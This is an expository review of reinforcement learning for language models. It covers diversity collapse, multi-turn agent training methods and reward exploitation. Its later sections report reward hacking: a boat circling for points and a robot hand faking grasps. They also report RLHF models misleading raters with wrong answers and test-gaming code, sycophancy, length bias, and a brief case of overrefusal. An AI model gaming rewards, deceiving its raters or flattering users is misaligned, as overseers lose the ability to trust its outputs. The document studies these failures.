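A model's average score can fall even as it learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Part of the apparent gain could be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

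They trace the losses to updates on problems where pass@$k$ has no room left to improve at large $k$. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at 1 to about 15 decimal places. Further updates on that problem can only concentrate probability on solutions that are already likely under the policy. When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems where all eight samples had failed, scoring each failure −1, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

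Their full method, which gives most weight to such problems, mainly kept pass@256 from falling. Compared with the base model, pass@256 changed by 0.4, 0 and 0.2 points on three benchmarks. It rose by 10 points on AIME 2025, but this is only three of 30 problems. Punishing failures also requires a model that has reasonable alternatives. Prakash and Buvanesh attributed the repeated characters in one of their failed runs to large negative updates.

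In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on the arithmetic game Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution.

| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Share of all solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

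Training first widened the model's range and then narrowed it, so the measured effect depends on which checkpoint is used for comparison. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format, which probably accounts for much of the early rise. The later narrowing happened mostly at the first move. For openings the trained model rarely chose, its success rate was 1.8%. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, the rate rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same help. The model had become better at completing these solutions, even though it was less likely to start them.

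Studies of the models' internal activity also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found no change in how clearly planted arithmetic errors showed up in its activity. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 reasoning-related features that were absent early in training and active at the end. Both findings can be true, because the first study looked for only one kind of error signal.

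The clearest increase in the range of problems models could solve came when a teacher supplied solutions. Cai and colleagues gave five models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond their limits, then ran GRPO, and repeated this for three rounds. The models had almost never sampled these solutions themselves. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

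## Tools and conversations bring back environment dynamics, 2022–2026

Writing a token always adds that token to the end of the text, but the effect of sending a message to a user or a command to a computer is uncertain, because the reply comes from a person or program outside the model. Assumption 2, that the environment responds by unknown and possibly random rules, therefore fails within a message but holds between messages.

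Direct evidence from people is scarce here. In the preference studies below, language models play the users and do most of the judging. Most of the tool-use studies train on automatic checks of success.

### Tokens inside turns, turns inside episodes

Suppose a user writes, "Remove the duplicates from my customer list." The list contains names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the user has not said which identifies a customer. The model can write code based on a guess, or it can ask. After three turns, a rater gives the conversation 9 points if the final code does what the user needs and 4 if it does not.

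| First message | Score for the message on its own | Chance that the final code fits | Average score for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code based on a guess | 6 | 30% | 5.5 |
| "Which field identifies a customer?" | 2 | 86% | 8.3 |

If the model asks a question, the user answers clearly 80% of the time, and the code then fits. Otherwise the model has to guess, with a 0.3 chance of being right, so the overall chance that the code fits is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. A policy trained on scores for single messages still learns to guess instead of asking, because the zero discount factor between turns, which Knox and colleagues criticised, gives no weight to later turns.

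Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, describe such a conversation as one decision process inside another. The outer process takes one step per message and the inner one takes one step per token. If $s_h$ is the conversation before turn $h$, $y_h$ the model's message and $o_h$ the reply, then

$$s_{h+1}=(s_h,y_h,o_h),\qquad o_h\sim p(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h,z_h).$$

Here $z_h$ stands for everything that affects the reply but does not appear in the text, such as the user's intentions or the files on a server.

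### Where the bandit argument fails

Ahmadian and colleagues' bandit argument relies on deterministic transitions, but the transitions between turns in the customer-list example are not deterministic. The second message should depend on the user's answer to the first, so writing all three messages in advance would mean guessing the field.

The prompts also begin to depend on the policy. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* explains that with a fixed set of prompts, the importance ratio only has to correct for the change in responses. But in a conversation, a policy that starts asking questions receives answers, so its later prompts differ from those in the old data.

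Part of the state is also hidden, since an agent that queries a database sees the results but not the rest of the database. Zhang's survey notes that an action with a bad outcome may still have been the best choice given what the agent could see. It also proves that text logs may not show even whether an action deserves positive or negative credit. Suppose support staff restart a device exactly when an account page, missing from the logs, shows a fault. Half the devices have a fault, and every case ends well. The logs would be the same whether restarting always works and faulty devices stay broken without it, or leaving devices alone always works and restarting a healthy one breaks it. Restarting every device rather than none would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second.

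Some actions are also impossible to undo. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner can't move it out. An agent that has changed a file needs a copy of the environment from before the change to return to an earlier turn. Even a harmless web search can return different results the second time.

### Preferences between whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues compared complete conversations instead of single replies. They argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user answers and how the model uses the answer.

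Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. A preference model takes two finished conversations and predicts which one the judge would prefer. The policy generates both conversations, and training reinforces the messages that lead to the preferred one. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which, ignoring the KL penalty, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. MTPO provably converges when it can store a separate value for every state. The version for language models uses a critic that predicts one value per turn.

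In the main experiment, the policy played a teacher, and a second model played a student whose preferred way of learning the teacher did not know at first. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences and judged the final comparisons, each based on 1,000 conversations.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
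| Best MTPO variant preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so these results show that the policy learned Gemini's preferences but not whether students would learn more.

Another baseline compared two replies at one turn, but the judge saw how each conversation ended. With a smaller model as the judge, this baseline did no better than judging the replies directly, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated as the policy changed. The value of a clarifying question depends on what the policy will do with the answer, which is a further reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes (assumption 8).

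### REFUEL: two futures from the same point

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, kept an ordinary reward model but used it to score whole conversations. Their method, REFUEL, collects data in three steps:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$.
3. Both conversations continue to the end, and the reward model gives them scores $R$ and $R'$.

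Training then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far one round can move the policy. The unknown normalising constant cancels, as in DPO, because both replies follow the same text.

In the customer-list example, suppose the model asks in one branch and guesses in the other. Asking scores 5 points higher in 60% of pairs, the two tie in 36%, and guessing scores 5 points higher in 4%. The squared error is smallest at the average difference, 2.8 points, which is the true difference in value between the two messages. The user's randomness therefore adds noise to the estimate but no bias. The token-level derivation of DPO does not rule out this bias, because it requires deterministic transitions.

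Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter one to simulate the user. They compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, the single-turn method it builds on. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to the original 8-billion-parameter model in 500 test conversations.

| Method | Earlier turns come from | Turns trained | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 5 (%) | Average of five turns (%) |
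|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Dataset | All | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | Current policy | All | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | | | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the policy's own conversations and training on every turn each added about 2.7 points to the average win rate, and together they added 5.1. Chance can move a single win rate by about two points, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one result. REFUEL's model beat the much larger Llama at turns 4 and 5 but not on average.

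A second experiment took the user's questions from a dataset, so they did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL still beat the best version of REBEL, by 79.6% to 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% to 80.2% on another. Part of its advantage therefore comes from training the model on conversations that include its own earlier messages, rather than from learning how users react.

### Judging one turn without repeating the episode

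REFUEL can return to any turn because its user is a language model. Agents that work with live websites or real people often cannot go back, and their episodes are longer, typically 10 to more than 100 turns according to Zhang. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. GRPO would assign the same advantage to every token the policy wrote in such an episode.

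ArCHer replaces repeated episodes with a critic that scores whole messages. The critic learns from stored conversations that a message is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s_h,y_h)\approx r_h+\gamma V(s_{h+1}).$$

REINFORCE gives every token in a message that message's advantage, so training within a message is ordinary single-response training with the critic in place of a reward model. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a token-level critic's error in estimating advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a message-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum message length in tokens. This factor is 7.6 for $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$.

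Experiments with ArCHer used GPT-2 on games such as Twenty Questions, in which each question lowers the score by one point. PPO improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new conversations per gradient step. It needed more than 100,000 conversations to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Because ArCHer reuses old conversations and PPO discards them, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of assigning credit to each turn. In another game, ArCHer became unstable when it stored only the latest 48 conversations, probably because the critic overfitted to them.

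*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the policy lacks. The agent writes a Python function for a simulated user, who knows the reference solution but only answers questions about it. The agent has to find out what the user wants by asking, while the critic can read the solution during training, much as the translation critic of Bahdanau and colleagues could read the correct translation. The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations, ranked by whether the final code passed hidden tests. It then ranks possible messages at each turn, and DPO trains the policy on these rankings.

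| Llama 8B on the programming task | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No conversation, no further training | 6.9 |
| Conversation, no further training | 22.4 |
| Multi-turn DPO, no critic | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic cannot see the solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic's scores not divided by message length | 3.6 |

Without the reference solution, using the critic gave worse results than using no critic. In the last version, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter until training collapsed. SWEET-RL also needed enough data to train its critic, and with 3,000 conversations it did worse than multi-turn DPO.

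### Comparing actions from the same page

In the token-level view, two different responses never share a state, but different episodes of an agent task can reach the same web page or room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this in GiGPO, the method introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. GiGPO runs several episodes of the same task, finds where they reached the same environment state, and compares the actions taken there to compute a local advantage for each. An action's total advantage is this local advantage plus the episode's GRPO-style advantage.

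Suppose two shopping episodes pass through the same search page. In the first, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it for a reward of 1. In the second, it moves to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the three choices on the search page compare as follows:

| Choice on the search page | Discounted return | Local advantage |
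|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the wrong item, then recover | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

Without discounting, the right and wrong items would receive the same credit, because both choices belong to the successful episode. Assumption 3, that later reward counts for less, is therefore useful again between turns. Even with discounting, the wrong item gets a positive local advantage, so the method ranks the choices correctly but does not penalise every mistake.

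Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups contained at least two visits to the same state. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs, for Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
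| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, no division by the standard deviation | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

PPO was the worst method with the smaller model but beat GRPO and RLOO with the larger one, so these results do not rule out critics for agents. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. False matches are a more serious problem, because two visits to the same page may differ in something hidden, such as the contents of the shopping basket.

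Research groups still used both methods in 2026. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models with GRPO and with GiGPO. *State2State* (2026) used GiGPO to test whether its preparatory training still helped when the algorithm already assigned credit to single steps. The first paper's GiGPO objective combines step-level advantages with a token-level loss.

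Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit, including 31 that address agents or both agents and reasoning. In a subset of 42 papers that two researchers coded in full, 24 methods addressed the problem that the text does not determine what happens next, but only 10 addressed hidden state. Some methods use a language model to estimate what would have happened after a different action. Zhang treats these estimates as proxies unless researchers check them against runs where the different action was actually taken.

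### Echo traps and templates

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen models on four tasks chosen to separate the difficulties of acting in an environment.

| Task | Several turns? | Random results? | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (choose between two options) | No | Yes | Collapse, later with PPO than with GRPO |
| Sokoban | Yes | No | Collapse, later with PPO than with GRPO |
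| Frozen Lake (cross slippery ice) | Yes | Yes | GRPO more stable than PPO |
| WebShop | Yes | Open-ended | Both methods succeeded |

Before a collapse, the model's reasoning shrank to a few fixed phrases, which Wang, Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". Rewards for different attempts at the same task became more alike before performance fell and gradients spiked. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the variation in reward dropped at step 40 and the average reward dropped at step 90.

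They attribute the instability to training over several turns, but their results only partly support this. Training collapsed on the bandit task, which has only one turn, but not on WebShop, which has several. The critic had mixed results because it smoothed the training signal on the first two tasks, but random slips on the ice made the value of a position hard to predict.

Their remedy is to train only on tasks where repeated attempts earn very different rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most variable rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. But in a random environment, some of this variation is luck. The same moves on slippery ice can succeed once and fail the next time, so the filter may also keep tasks that teach the policy little.

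A later study found a failure that the usual measure of variety misses. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The last term is the variety of reasoning for a single input $X$, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways for each task and still draw on the same stock of phrases for all of them. The estimate of $I(X;Z)$ compares how well a piece of reasoning fits its own prompt with how well it fits the other prompts in the batch. It had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

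They attribute the failure to weak rewards. If all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update, and neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the task. Responses to different prompts can therefore become more alike even when a penalty keeps responses to the same prompt varied.

### Why the loss skips tool output

An agent's transcript mixes text generated by the policy with text returned by tools, such as the contents of a web page. The policy can compute a probability for every token, including those it did not generate, so developers mask tool output by leaving its tokens out of the loss. The policy still receives those tokens as context.

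The reason lies in the probability of an episode:

$$\prod_h\Bigl[\prod_t\pi_\theta(y_{h,t}\mid s_h,y_{h,<t})\Bigr]\,p(o_h,z_{h+1}\mid s_h,y_h,z_h).$$

The environment's factors do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the policy gradient, as the walking robot's physics did. ArCHer's update therefore sums only over the tokens in the agent's own messages.

Without a mask, the loss would also contain the network's log-probability for each tool reply, multiplied by an advantage. Averaged over possible replies, the gradient of that log-probability is

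$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid s,y)\bigr]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The corresponding average is zero for the policy's own tokens, which is why a baseline adds no bias, but it is usually nonzero for tool output. Without masking, a positive advantage would train the policy to imitate the tool, and a negative one would train it to predict the tool badly. If a coding agent's successful episodes end with a tool's report that all tests passed, an unmasked loss would make the policy more likely to write that report itself, even if no test had run. Tool output can also be much longer than the action that produced it. If a 50-token command returns a 5,000-token page, about 99% of the tokens come from the tool.

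The mask also matters for importance ratios. The environment's probability factors are the same under the old and new policies, so they cancel in the exact ratio. A length-normalised ratio such as GSPO's should therefore average over only the policy's own tokens.

### How close agents are to robots

| | Walking robot | Single response | Agent with users or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | Depends on physics outside the policy | Old text plus a chosen token | Old text plus an uncertain reply |
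| What the policy sees | The body's posture and velocities | The whole text | The transcript, but not everything behind it |
| Returning to an earlier state | Requires a simulator that allows it | Requires only the text | Requires a copy of the environment |
| True reward | At every step | Usually once, at the end | Usually once, at the end |
| Starting policy | Near-random | Pretrained | Pretrained |

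For many agents, assumption 2 holds more strongly between turns than it did for the walking robot. The robot's simulator is deterministic apart from noise in the starting posture, and the policy observes almost everything that matters. A user, however, can answer the same question in different ways and may never mention the most important fact. Researchers have brought back critics, discounting and reuse of old experience as possible remedies, although GRPO, which has no critic, remains a common baseline.

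Agents still differ from the robots of 2017 in that they start from a pretrained model. Wang, Wang and colleagues credit the success of both algorithms on WebShop to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial reward, which made a critic less necessary. The programming agent in *SWEET-RL* could already triple its success rate by using a conversation before any further training.

Text also makes states harder to compare. A robot's posture is a short list of numbers, and similar postures have similar numbers. But two transcripts can differ in thousands of tokens while the underlying website is in the same state, or match exactly while a hidden file differs. A critic that takes transcripts as input has to learn which differences matter. GiGPO avoids this problem only where the environment reveals a state that GiGPO can match.

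The reward differs most from control. The robot's speed can be measured at every step, but nobody can directly measure how much a clarifying question or a search contributed. Twenty Questions subtracts a point for each question, which penalizes longer games but does not show whether a question was good. The turn-level scores in ArCHer, *SWEET-RL* and GiGPO are all estimated from later results, so assumption 1, that each step earns its own reward, still does not hold, even though environment dynamics have returned.

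## Reward exploitation in control and in text, 2016–2026

Reward exploitation means scoring highly on a reward signal without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers have reported it in video games, simulated robots, chat models and coding agents. The evidence ranges from a single video clip to controlled experiments. One example from a control task and one from text generation can show that the failure is possible in both, but not that it is equally common or has the same cause.

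### A circling boat and a robot hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

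DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so circling could keep earning reward and became the best policy.

The robot hand learned to grasp an object from human judgments instead of a game score. According to OpenAI, it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth. Unlike the boat's score, which left out the real goal, the raters were judging the right goal, but they could not see whether the robot had achieved it.

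Both cases are anecdotes, and neither account includes the number of training runs that went wrong. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models are better evidence from control, because Ibarz and colleagues could check the predicted reward against the game score. Researchers have tested language models in a very similar way, which makes this the best-supported parallel between the two settings.

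### Over-optimisation against a gold reward model

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true effect.

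The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it follows

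$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and β here is not the KL coefficient. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ in the first formula and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ in the second.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak occurs at about 150 samples per prompt. Choosing the best of 10,000 samples would give a gold score of only 0.81. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it at $n=60{,}000$.

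Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, which Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

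The gold model's labels were also always correct by its own standard, so the laws describe errors that arise when a network learns from a limited set of correct labels. They do not cover raters who prefer the wrong answer, because the gold score would then be wrong too.

### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can decline in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Pythia on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with human-written summaries.

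For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak restraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses. The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues and a curve with the best-of-$n$ shape both fitted the win rates well, and about equally so. The data therefore support the rise and fall but do not establish which formula is correct.

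Among models of the same size, the accuracy with which the implied rewards ranked pairs of responses during training barely predicted the win rate.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this kind of gap "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of control in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to choose actions. The model with the lowest average prediction error does not necessarily lead to the highest reward, since it may be wrong in the situations that matter for the task.

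RLHF has three objectives. The reward model should agree with raters, though it does so in at most 60–75% of test comparisons. The policy should maximise the reward model's score, and the finished model should do well in whatever evaluation its developers use. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. Lambert and Calandra argue this mostly from examples, such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. The weak correlations that Rafailov and colleagues measured are stronger evidence.

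### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection depends on how often extreme errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The learned reward is the true value of a response plus an error. An error distribution is light-tailed if the probability of large errors falls exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that, with probability $10/t$, it picks a response whose error is above $t$. This raises its average reward by roughly 10 or more. The table shows the policy's resulting KL divergence from the reference model.

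| Chance of an error above $t$ in the reference model | KL cost, $t=1{,}000$ | KL cost, $t=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-2}$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with almost no divergence by choosing more and more extreme responses less and less often. Some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while their true value is no higher than the reference model's. The proof for language models relies on deterministic transitions and a return that depends only on the finished text. It shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO finds them.

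If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true value in practice.

They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, because a policy that used the best text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart has been proven possible but has not appeared in the reward models tested, and limiting the reward to a fixed range rules it out.

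### Wrong answers that convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to test whether language models fool their raters, as the robot hand once did on video. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and did not know whether it came from the model before or after PPO training.

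| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before PPO (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Only the question-answering rewards came from human judgments. For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

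The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test a rater tried. In one example, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the rater's first test.

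Raters did not try less hard after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. Models trained with true correctness as the reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem. The evidence is weaker for programs because only ten students judged them and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Raters were misled by what they could see in both settings, but only text has a controlled measurement of this failure. The robot's developers could improve the raters' view by drawing a few lines in the scene. For text, Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses the model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

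### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, has no close counterpart in the robot experiments. A simulated walker receives no information about the person who will rate its clip, whereas a chat user may state an opinion in the prompt and then rate the reply.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, some expert testers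 felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users in its trial liked the model.

This account shows that user approval can hide a failure. It does not show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published only an early assessment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a learned reward makes the problem worse. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Under the best policy $\pi^*$ for a given KL penalty, the rate of agreement changes by

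$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right),$$

where β is again the KL coefficient. Sycophancy grows if agreeing responses are over-represented among those with very high rewards, even if they score worse on average.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. One in ten of the agreeing replies is especially charming and scores 5, the others score 0, and every correction scores 1. Corrections therefore have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. With a strong penalty for departing from the reference model (β = 10), the best policy agrees 29% of the time, slightly less than the reference model. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it agrees 71% of the time. A developer who tested only the strongly penalised model would wrongly conclude that the other also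 agrees less often than the reference model.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to raters who favour agreement. Evidence is mixed on how common such raters are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of responses to predict people's choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), that analysis showed that users tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs. The later paper's own analysis of three datasets found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

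In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after every training stage to find when sycophancy appears. The table shows four of the nine comparisons, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark and model | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
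| Echoing opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Echoing opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Giving up correct answers, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on demonstrations. OLMo's opinion score rose most in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

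These results weaken the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They are consistent with the theorem, which allows preference training to increase or decrease sycophancy. They do not contradict OpenAI's account, because all three models learned from preference data with DPO or a variant, without PPO or live user ratings.

### Length bias

In control, researchers could fix the length of clips and episodes. A language model decides when to stop, so it can earn more reward by writing more if the reward model favours long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's success comes from longer responses. They compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training to see how much of the gain was unrelated to length. They also trained a policy on a reward that depended only on how close a response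 came to a target length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions) | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before PPO, with language models judging in place of humans. Any bias these judges have towards long answers does not explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples from the pre-PPO model gave longer answers than PPO with the length-only reward, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, PPO with the length-only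 reward won only 53% and 51% on these datasets.

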